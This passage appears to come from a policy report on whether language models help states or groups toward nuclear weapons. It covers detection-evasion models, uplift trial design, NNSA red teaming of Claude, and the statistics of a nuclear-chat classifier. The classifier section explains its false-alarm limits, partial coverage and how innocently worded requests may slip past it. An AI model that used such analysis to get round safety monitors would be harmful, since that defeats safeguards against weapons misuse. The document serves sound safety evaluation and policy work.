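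The experts also thought that analysts overestimate how inventive armed groups are. Most such groups use methods they know, and conventional weapons are usually easier to get and control. This is a reason to expect few attempts at a nuclear weapon, even if a model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

### Which states would gain most

Speed matters to a government partly because a shorter programme is easier to hide. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret programme has a 20 percent chance of discovery each year. It would then have a 33 percent chance of staying hidden for five years and a 51 percent chance for three.

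A language model can help a state build its first weapon sooner only if it shortens the slowest part of the work. If a state needs five years to produce material and four to develop a design, and does both at once, finishing the design in two years doesn't produce a weapon any sooner. Help with design saves more time for a state that already has the material.

Specialists disagree about which states would benefit most. Bajema and Zarka think AI could affect countries newly pursuing nuclear weapons more than established powers, which have already refined their designs. An inexperienced state might use AI to sort through technical literature or work out how a foreign component was made. But elsewhere they write that states with strong expertise and classified data have the most to gain, and that AI is of limited use to states without such data. If both views are right, the main beneficiaries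 would be the few states that have capable scientists and some useful data but no finished design.

Austin Long, a nuclear policy specialist at MIT, thinks that "the rich will get richer". His essay appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists report on a February 2026 roundtable that dealt mainly with the command and control of existing weapons. Long wrote the essay for participants to read beforehand, so it is his own view, not a finding of the roundtable.

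He argues that AI needs data on how weapons perform, and that the United States has the most, followed by other long-established nuclear powers. He thinks AI is unlikely to change the growth of existing arsenals or the spread of weapons to new states without such data and an investment in modelling. China may be an exception, in his view. It can afford the computing but has less test data than the United States or Russia. If it obtained more data or resumed full-scale testing, AI might help it improve its designs very rapidly.

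Long's argument is strongest for advanced warheads. If a new nuclear state can manage a simple first design without test data, as the American studies from the 1990s suggested, AI might help with that design even if it could do little for later ones. In another essay in the same report, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives a reason to expect that help to be small, writing that the Manhattan Project's scientists already understood that withholding any single secret could not stop a determined state.

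### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog examine whether AI could make it easier for a state to hide a weapon programme. They define a *Relative Advantage Index*:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

Here P(t) is a proliferator's ability to evade detection after t years, not the chance of success that P stood for earlier. D(t) is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to detect the programme. To reflect a general belief that detectors have a clear lead, Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 for 2025, so the index starts at −30.

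P then follows a *logistic* curve, which climbs quickly at first and levels off as it approaches a ceiling, in this case 120:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate, g, differs between scenarios. D increases in steps because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. In the basic version, D rises by five points in year 3 and four more in year 7.

A second formula turns the index into a chance of detection, which is 98 percent at −10, 55 percent at zero and 12 percent at +10. The results therefore depend mostly on when P overtakes D. The table shows this date for each scenario, calculated from the formulas, and the chance that at least one secret attempt goes undetected within ten years. The last column assumes governments make three larger improvements in detection, in years 1, 3 and 6.

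| Scenario | Growth rate g | P overtakes D after | Chance of an undetected attempt | Chance with better detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.23 | 6.3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 0.33 | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 1.19 | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if the technology that aids proliferation improves slowly, but hardly at all if it improves very fast. In the fastest scenario, that technology overtakes detection only about four months later than it would without the better detectors. Governments would then have to rely more on restricting the technology or giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

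In another version, attempts become more frequent as hiding gets easier, up to four times the original rate. The chance of an undetected attempt in the fastest scenario then reaches 76 percent, or 59 percent with better detection. The slowest scenario doesn't change, because P never gets far enough ahead for more states to make an attempt.

These percentages are based on assumptions rather than measurements. The basic version assumes one secret attempt every twenty years, or 0.05 a year, and gives each attempt up to a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. Together these give 0.045 undetected attempts for each year that P is well ahead. In the fastest scenario P leads for 8.9 years, so the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.40 (8.9 × 0.045), the same as in the full simulation. The simulation therefore adds little to the assumptions about when P overtakes D and how often states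 try.

The attempt rate has some historical support. Allison and Herzog count four secret programmes discovered since 1991, two of which began before then. The other two give a rate of about 0.06 a year. But the count can't include undiscovered programmes, which are what the model is about.

The growth rates have weaker support. They come from the spread of technologies such as 3D printing, the historical pace of improvement in computer chips, and a claim that some AI capabilities double every seven months. None of these measures how well a state can hide a weapon programme. For example, a model might get much better at mathematics without helping a state hide a large building from satellites.

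Small changes to the assumptions can also have large effects. Allison and Herzog report that their results are stable when they change the initial gap by a fifth. But if P starts at 10 instead of 20, which is no less plausible, detectors stay ahead for the whole decade in the slowest scenario, and the expected number of undetected attempts falls from 0.17 to less than 0.01. The ten-year limit matters too, because with better detection the slowest scenario looks almost free of risk, yet P would overtake D about four months after the simulation ends unless governments improved detection again.

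The model also counts attempts that stay hidden, whether or not they produce a working weapon. A state could conceal its programme for ten years and still fail to build one.

### Why new technology may help less than expected

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, expects the net effect of emerging technologies to be small. He divides their spread into four stages: a state gains access to a technology, puts it into use, and reorganises its existing programme around it, and then other countries respond. A technology can fail to help at any stage.

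Montgomery's main example is the network run by A. Q. Khan, who stole plans for uranium enrichment equipment from Urenco, a European consortium, and took them to Pakistan. The network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they omitted the reasons for the designers' choices. Pakistan abandoned a simpler project of its own to work from them. Montgomery cites an estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simpler equipment themselves.

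The network also made its customers easier to catch. They all used similar parts, so intelligence agencies knew what to look for. The network's exposure also revealed details of several countries' programmes. North Korea made better use of what it bought, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the enrichment technology didn't bring that test forward.

The case is good evidence that access to technology can slow a programme down. It is weaker evidence about language models, which can answer questions, unlike Khan's plans. With a model, Pakistan might have discovered that a page was missing or got a possible explanation for a designer's choice of material. The model's answers might also have led Pakistan to persist with a design that was too ambitious.

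Montgomery's point about organisations applies more directly to AI. Bajema and Zarka also note that AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same teams, and that bureaucracy can slow or derail attempts to combine their work. Allison and Herzog reply that most states will already have people who can use commercial AI, but this addresses only part of the problem. A scientist can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but the people running a secret programme also have to decide which of its answers to trust and whether to change plans because of them.

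Using AI may give intelligence agencies new evidence, as Khan's parts did. A government that sends its questions to a foreign company's model risks revealing them to the company. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but then it has to find the hardware and staff.

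## Running a nuclear version of the biology uplift trials

The evidence on who would gain from a language model is mostly expert opinion, history and invented numbers. In biology, researchers have begun to measure the effect directly with *uplift trials*, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare their results. In principle, the same method could measure how much a model raises *k*, the chance of reaching an adequate nuclear design.

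Gupta and colleagues, who ran the Amazon smuggling trial, list ten earlier studies with human participants. Nine were wholly or mainly about biology, and the tenth covered several kinds of weapon together.

### What the method guards against

If volunteers could choose whether to use a model, the more technical ones might prefer it, and their better results would partly reflect their own skill. Random assignment balances such differences between the groups on average, including differences that nobody thought to measure. The control group, which usually has the internet but no model, provides the baseline.

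Graders shouldn't know which group produced the work they are marking, because someone who expects models to help may mark the model group's work more generously. In the Amazon trial, staff removed giveaway remarks such as "the LLM told me" from the plans before the experts saw them.

Researchers also need to choose the main outcome in advance. If a model has no effect and a study measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can report that one and ignore the rest.

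### Trials of written plans

The early trials asked people to plan a biological attack on paper. In a 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, 15 teams wrote plans using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts' ratings of the two sets of plans did not differ significantly. According to Gupta and colleagues, the p-value was 0.64, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64 percent of the time. The study used models from the summer of 2023, and with only 15 teams it could have detected only a very large effect.

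OpenAI's trial of the same year compared GPT-4 plus the web with the web alone, using 50 experts and 50 students. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, and the students' by 0.25. People who know more may therefore get more out of a model, but the trial was too small to establish this.

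Anthropic found a much larger effect in 2025. People using its Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). But each group had only eight to ten people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the averages a lot. A score 2.53 times as high also doesn't make an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed, because one wrong step can make a mostly correct plan fail.

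A more recent trial shows why the control group matters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which 20 participants planned with either Beam, Reflection's new model, or Kimi K3, another company's model. No group was limited to the internet. The difference between the two groups was not significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because both models might have helped a great deal and by about the same amount. It tests only whether releasing Beam would add to what Kimi K3 already provides, and 20 participants are too few to settle that.

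### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the test in a laboratory rather than on paper. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 participants the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, both groups worked on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus, using harmless substitutes. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use.

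The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2 percent), as did five without (6.6 percent). One more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal, so the difference doesn't show that models made people worse at the tasks.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a model modestly reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

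Other results also suggest a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, and the model group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, though, because anyone who fails an early step is also missing from the later ones.

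The effect was much smaller than specialists had expected. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with models and 12 percent without. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results surprised many experts. Earlier tests of the models alone help to explain the expectations. A member of the trial team writes in a post for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

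### Why plans and physical work can give different answers

Zhang and colleagues tested several of the same models on written and computer-based biology problems and found a large effect. Their 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5 percent without a model to more than 17 percent with one. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds. On three of the four question sets that experts had also answered, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. Assignment was only partly random, because ten participants alternated between working with and without a model in a fixed order, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

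One reason for the contrast with the laboratory is that a model can produce a written answer by itself, while laboratory work needs a person to carry out the steps. Models working alone often did better on the written tasks than the novices using them.

A single mistake also matters more in physical work than in a written plan. A plan that gets 19 of 20 steps right might score 95 percent, but the work itself could fail because of the one wrong step. A person with a 95 percent chance of getting each step right would complete all 20 only 36 percent of the time.

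Grading instructions can widen the difference. Gupta and colleagues told their experts to judge each part of a plan as if the earlier parts had succeeded, and not to mark down brief notes if the writer could probably have added the detail. That was fair to people working under a time limit, but it hides the kind of gap that stops a real project. A laboratory is easier than a written test in one respect, because participants can learn from failure. Hong and colleagues allowed them unlimited attempts, while the author of a bad plan may never find out what was wrong with it.

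Tacit knowledge probably explains part of the result. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that techniques are easier to show than to describe. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations, found that the models had often given wrong advice. It also reports that models from 2026 give better advice. If so, a repeat of the trial might find more uplift even if the participants were no more skilful. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* tests newer models on 100 routine problems of interpreting laboratory data, but the AI agents work without novices, so the test can't show whether newer models would give novices more uplift.

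Making a nuclear weapon involves both written and hands-on work. A trial of *k* would resemble the written studies, in which models have helped most, because a design is a document. A trial of *b*, the chance of building the device, would resemble the laboratory study.

### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the model group would succeed, for which about 75 people in each group would have been enough. The true rates were far lower, and a rare success is hard to study. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

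n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent *power*, meaning it would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the bracketed part is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 430 people in each group.

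| Success without a model | Success with a model | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
| 5% | 15% | 138 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,210 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

According to the paper reporting it, the laboratory trial had only an estimated 36 percent chance, approximately, of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

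A trial that scores participants needs fewer people than one that records only success or failure. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups' average scores, with the same power, takes 63 people in each group. This is one reason planning studies appeal to developers, although a higher score may not bring anyone closer to a working device.

### Who would take part in a nuclear trial

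The Nth Country Experiment at Livermore had one team and no control group. One success in one attempt gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.5 to 100 percent for the success rate of such teams. The experiment's ground rules are still a useful starting point for a new trial.

The choice of participants matters more than in biology. The Amazon trial's nuclear arm had three groups of 44 to 46 people, none of whom had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training partly because they believed such people could already plan or carry out an attack unaided. For nuclear weapons, that belief assumes the answer to the question in dispute. Results from beginners would also reveal little about the groups that might obtain nuclear material.

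Small teams of people with technical degrees would be a better choice, but they are expensive. Suppose a model raises k from 0.3 to 0.6, the invented values used earlier. Detecting this would take 40 teams in each group. If each team needed three person-years, as the Livermore physicists did, the trial would take 240 person-years. If k rose only from 0.05 to 0.10, the trial would take nearly 2,600.

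A shorter deadline would reduce the cost, but it would turn the trial into a test of speed. If the trial lasted several years, the models it tested would be obsolete before it ended.

### The control group, the tasks and the marking

Both groups would need the web, ordinary software and public physics codes, along with staff to run calculations. Otherwise the model's measured benefit would include help that anyone can already get. Keeping models away from the control group takes some effort, because search engines now include them. Hong and colleagues blocked them on the participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use. A third group with a freely available open-weight model would help a developer decide whether to release a new one, though it would increase the trial's size by half.

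The main task would be to produce a complete design on paper. Shorter tasks could test how well the same people find a flaw in a calculation or choose between conflicting sources. If the trial also covered *b*, participants could make a harmless engineering part that is hard to make well, and graders could check it with a measuring instrument rather than by opinion.

Experienced weapon designers would have to mark the designs, since nobody else could reliably tell an adequate design from one that only looks plausible. In the Amazon trial, at least two technical experts marked each plan, and another joined them if they disagreed widely. A nuclear trial could do the same, and an editor could remove signs of which group had produced each design.

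The organisers would have to define "adequate" before the trial began. Livermore set no figure for the yield, so people could argue afterwards about whether the team had succeeded. The definition would also have to distinguish a crude device from a reliable warhead. Because complete designs might be rare, the organisers should also define some intermediate stages in advance.

### How the participants' work could become secret

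A participant who used only public sources could still produce Restricted Data, as the Livermore physicists did. Dobson and colleagues report that someone called their briefing "Unclassified-Restricted Data", though it was legally secret.

The same rules would apply to a design written with a chatbot, and probably to much of the conversation that produced it. Participants would therefore need clearances, and the model would have to run on secure computers instead of a company's public service. The wording of a web search could also reveal what a team had worked out, so the organisers might have to supply a stored copy of a large part of the web, which would make the baseline less realistic.

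Requiring clearances would also limit what the trial could show. People who can pass a security investigation and wait months for the result aren't typical novices, and they differ even more from terrorists. Random assignment would still make the comparison fair, but the size of the effect might not be the same for other people.

The grades would be as sensitive as the designs, because grading one design as workable and another as not would provide the confirmation that the government's no-comment policy exists to prevent. The graders couldn't publish their reasons, and the organisers might not be able to tell even the participants how they had done.

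### Safer substitutes

Some of these problems disappear if the trial uses a different task or keeps its details secret.

| Substitute | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Civil reactor problems | Whether a model helps people set up simulations, notice errors and judge results | Performance on weapon problems, where conditions differ and much of the data is secret |
| Judging historical sources | Whether a model helps people spot hoaxes, copied claims and mistakes | Whether they could turn sound information into a design |
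| Secret trial with published summary figures | The effect of a particular model on k | Anything that would let outsiders check the tasks or the marking |

Civil reactor problems have the great advantage of real answers, since participants could predict measurements that nobody had yet published. The organisers would have to choose the problems carefully, because some reactor knowledge also applies to producing plutonium. If a model gave no help with civil problems, it would be unlikely to help with weapon design. A large benefit with civil problems would be harder to interpret, since they have textbooks, worked examples and open discussion that weapon design lacks.

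A test of historical judgement would be the cheapest and easiest to publish. Participants could assess, for example, old claims about red mercury or documents that historians have since exposed as fakes. Each person could answer many questions, which reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion, because a careful person tends to do well across questions. With 40 questions each and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the effective number of answers is the total divided by 1 + 39 × 0.1, or 4.9. Fifty-three people in each group would then provide about as much information as 432 people answering one question each. The main weakness is that models may have been trained on the historians' conclusions.

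Only a secret trial could measure k itself. Such a trial is plausible, since the US nuclear agency already tests models behind closed doors. To be useful to outsiders, the published summary would have to include the number of teams, their general level of training, the baseline, the success rate in each group and the margin of error. Livermore's announcement of success included none of these.

Some safeguards could make the summary more believable. Hong and colleagues assigned people to groups using public random numbers from a US standards agency, so anyone could check that nobody had tampered with the assignment. The organisers of a secret trial could publish a digital fingerprint of their analysis plan before starting, and cleared auditors could later confirm that the plan hadn't changed, although the public would still have to trust the auditors. The organisers should also commit in advance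 to publishing the result. A government that released only reassuring figures would mislead people, but publishing a frightening one might encourage attempts and point would-be users towards a particular model.

### Would the trial create the danger it measures?

A full trial with 432 people in each group and success rates of 5 and 10 percent should produce about 65 adequate weapon designs, which is the outcome everyone wants to prevent. Markers would separate these designs from nearly 800 failures, and the stored conversations would show which questions had led to them. The trial would also give several hundred people months of practice at designing weapons. None of them would gain fissile material, so the absolute danger might remain small, but a leak could help a government or group that already had some.

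The laboratory trial reduced a similar danger by splitting the work into tasks that used unrelated, harmless materials, and nobody combined the tasks into a complete project. An advisory board that included biosecurity and national security specialists considered the risks of publication before approving it. A nuclear trial could also give each team only part of the problem. But the Livermore physicists found that much of the difficulty was working out what to ask. Giving people well-defined parts would do some of that work for them, so the trial could miss the help that matters most.

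Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what the trial would measure. If k is already close to 1, the designs would add little to what people can find for themselves, so the trial would be fairly safe but would find little uplift. If k is low and models raise it sharply, the result would be far more valuable, but the designs would also be far more valuable to anyone who stole them. Because the organisers can't know in advance which is true, they have good reason to begin with reactor problems and historical sources, and to attempt a full design trial only if a model helps substantially with both.

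## What governments and developers have tested

Nuclear specialists at the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have questioned models in secret. The NNSA is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons and tries to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. No government has announced a full design trial.

### Secret tests and unpublished results

The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the pilot programme started with Claude 3 Sonnet, moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ran until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment.

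Experts tested the models by *red teaming*, which means trying to make a system do what it shouldn't. They looked for ways someone could misuse the models to develop a weapon. The secret setting gave them an advantage over outside researchers, because people with access to classified data can tell whether an answer about weapons is right.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations. When it described the project in August 2025, it mentioned a year of red teaming but gave no figure for uplift.

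Red teaming alone could not have produced such a figure, because it has no control group. The NNSA's results might also overstate what a novice would get from the same model, because its testers knew what to ask. The Livermore physicists had found that knowing what to ask was a major part of the problem.

### How far government testing reaches

The US government wanted tests that were faster than a year of red teaming. In October 2024, President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* gave the Department of Energy 120 days to seek to develop rapid, systematic tests of AI models' nuclear and radiological risks. According to the department's June 2025 overview, *AI*, the NNSA leads this work for the whole government.

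The agency apparently still couldn't test models quickly at the end of 2025. That December it began a $28.4 million project to modernise its computer systems. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* says that limited infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Agencies that ask for money have a reason to stress their shortcomings, so the problem may have been less serious. The money also covers two other projects, on wildfires and radiological emergencies.

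FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that in mid-2026 the NNSA authorised its first cloud system for processing secret and Restricted Data across the agency. The agency intends it mainly for its own scientific work, but it might also make it easier to test commercial models alongside secret material.

Other agencies now test models too. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks in classified environments (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). In June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order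 seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

The order is a weak tool for managing nuclear risk. Participation is voluntary, and the government will decide which models count as "frontier" by testing their ability to hack computers (National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*). A model that was very good at nuclear physics but ordinary at hacking could fall outside it, though few models may fit that description, because the strongest ones tend to be strong at both. Thirty days is also a short time for nuclear specialists to examine a model, especially if they can't automate much of the work.

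Voluntary testing also depends on good relations between companies and the government. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow it "any lawful use" of its models, although the White House approved a separate arrangement with the National Security Agency (The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*). The Decoder does not report whether the dispute affected the nuclear tests.

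### A classifier built from a list of warning signs

The NNSA's red teaming did lead to one public product, a *classifier*, which is a separate model that labels conversations as harmful or benign. The agency listed signs that distinguish work on a weapon from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the signs with Anthropic, whose staff used them to build the classifier.

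Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the agency and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. They then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't say whether its staff had already used these prompts to refine the classifier. If they had, the figures would somewhat overstate its accuracy on new prompts.

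### What the figures imply

Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful and benign prompts, but the three percentages reveal their proportions. Since the classifier flagged no benign prompts, all its mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8 percent of the whole test. If *h* is the harmful share of the test, then:

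0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If there were about 300, roughly 220 were harmful and 80 benign, and the classifier missed about a dozen of the harmful ones.

Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of benign conversations would still flag none of 80 about 45 percent of the time (0.99⁸⁰), and one that wrongly flags 4 percent would flag none about 4 percent of the time. The test result is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate from zero to about 4 percent.

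This range matters because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects are harmful (these numbers are invented). At the measured detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
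| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 4 percent, a reviewer would read more than 400 innocent conversations for each harmful one. That rate is an upper limit, and the real one is probably lower. But to show with 95 percent confidence that it was below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

The headline accuracy of 96 percent also depends on the mixture of prompts. Labelling every prompt harmful would have scored 73 percent on Anthropic's test. In the hypothetical million conversations, labelling everything benign would be 99.99 percent accurate but would miss every harmful conversation.

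### False alarms and misses in real use

Anthropic has deployed the classifier on part of its traffic. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, gave the company enough context to recognise them as harmless.

Such a step can help a lot. If it cleared 99 percent of the 40,000 false alarms in the worst case above and kept 95 percent of the genuine ones, about 400 false alarms and 90 genuine ones would remain. The genuine share of alarms would rise from 0.2 to 18 percent. Anthropic has not published the real rates. News events make many people ask similar questions at once, so false alarms will tend to come in bursts, and an average rate would understate the work they cause.

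Anthropic says the classifier flagged prompts from company red teamers who didn't know it was running, and cites this as evidence that the classifier catches real attempts. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but the red teamers' prompts were deliberately concerning, and someone with a serious project would probably try to sound innocent.

Another weakness is coverage. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited amount of traffic. If the classifier checked a random tenth of all conversations, it would catch a given harmful conversation 9.5 percent of the time. It would have about a 39 percent chance of catching at least one of five such conversations by the same user, assuming it was equally likely to detect each one. The chance would be lower if the user's wording evaded detection every time.

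Even a perfect classifier would not measure how much the model adds to open sources. It labels a conversation by its subject and apparent purpose, so it may flag one in which the user learned nothing they couldn't have found in a library. It also can't monitor an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

### Can a model leak secrets it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, raised a more basic objection when she spoke to the magazine Wired in October 2025. According to the institute's summary, Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there are none for the classifier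 to protect.

She is right that a model can't reproduce a secret measurement that was not in its training data. If the NNSA's testers found no dangerous answers, this would be an obvious explanation, and little of the safety could be attributed to the classifier. Her objection also applies to the tests, because a model's failure to reveal secrets it was never trained on is weak evidence about its other abilities.

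However, her argument doesn't cover everything a model might do. The Livermore physicists had no secret sources either, yet their design was legally secret. A model might likewise help someone combine public facts or carry out a calculation. The open literature may also contain secrets, so no one can be sure that a model trained on the web hasn't seen any.

In its August announcement, two months before Khlaaf's interview, Anthropic justified the work by saying that it needs to keep checking whether models can provide dangerous technical knowledge as they become more capable. That is a fair argument for building a monitoring system early, but it doesn't show that Claude could give meaningful help in 2025. Without the NNSA's findings, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier addressed a present danger or a future one.

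### How developers treat nuclear risk

OpenAI has changed how it classifies nuclear risk. Under the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as a single category. The April 2025 revision moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "Research Categories". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes these as areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

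The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts nuclear weapons back under CBRN but gives them no threshold of their own. Its second tier covers help for novices with known biological or chemical threats. The third covers new threats and automated production, but its examples are biological. A model could therefore give a great deal of help with a nuclear weapon without reaching either tier as written.

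OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. It can't take this precaution where it has no threshold. Its general definition of systemic risk still applies, since it includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident.

OpenAI's explanation for having no nuclear threshold is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This is a good reason to distrust a company's own tests, but a weaker reason to have no threshold, because a company could define an unacceptable level of help and let the government test for it.

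OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version of its o1 model without safety training. Like the NNSA's work, this testing could show what a model knows but not what it adds to other sources. The "High" rating in OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 covers only biology and chemistry.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies the same threshold to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A new, lower threshold covers attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

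Because Google's test depends on expected harm, it measures absolute rather than relative uplift. If a group has almost no chance of obtaining fissile material, a model could make its success ten times as likely without reaching the threshold. The wording also leaves out well-resourced actors, so a model that helped only governments would not reach it either, although governments are the most able to use help with a nuclear weapon.

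Google uses a different comparison when it decides whether to release a model, considering what other public models can do. It may accept more risk if those models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards. Google also writes that some of its measures protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt similar ones.

A joint threshold can also make it unclear which weapon a verdict is based on. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes looking for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give attackers meaningful uplift, treating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. A verdict reached this way may rest almost entirely on findings about biological weapons.

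In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Separating the results by weapon type was useful because a combined figure might have hidden that finding or suggested that it also applied to nuclear weapons.

The trial's nuclear result is hard to compare with companies' safety rules. Gupta and colleagues note that these rules mostly concern whether a model enables people to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. The trial's chemical and biological tasks included producing an agent and turning it into a weapon, but its nuclear task covered only smuggling.

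| Developer | Treatment of nuclear weapons | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of CBRN, with no threshold of their own | Tools available in 2021, for biology and chemistry |
| Google | Covered by a joint CBRN threshold | No generative AI |
| Amazon, in its trial | Separate result, for smuggling only | The internet and a traditional search engine |

The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's. These differences also make it hard to combine the companies' findings into an overall view of nuclear risk.

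### Whether a model can be "born secret"

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons whatever its source, and the companies can't change it as they can their own thresholds. Zhang and Henderson, two Princeton researchers, argue that the Act may already apply to language models.

The government argued in the *Progressive* case that combining public facts can be dangerous. By that reasoning, a model that combined such facts into instructions for a weapon might produce Restricted Data even if its training data contained none.

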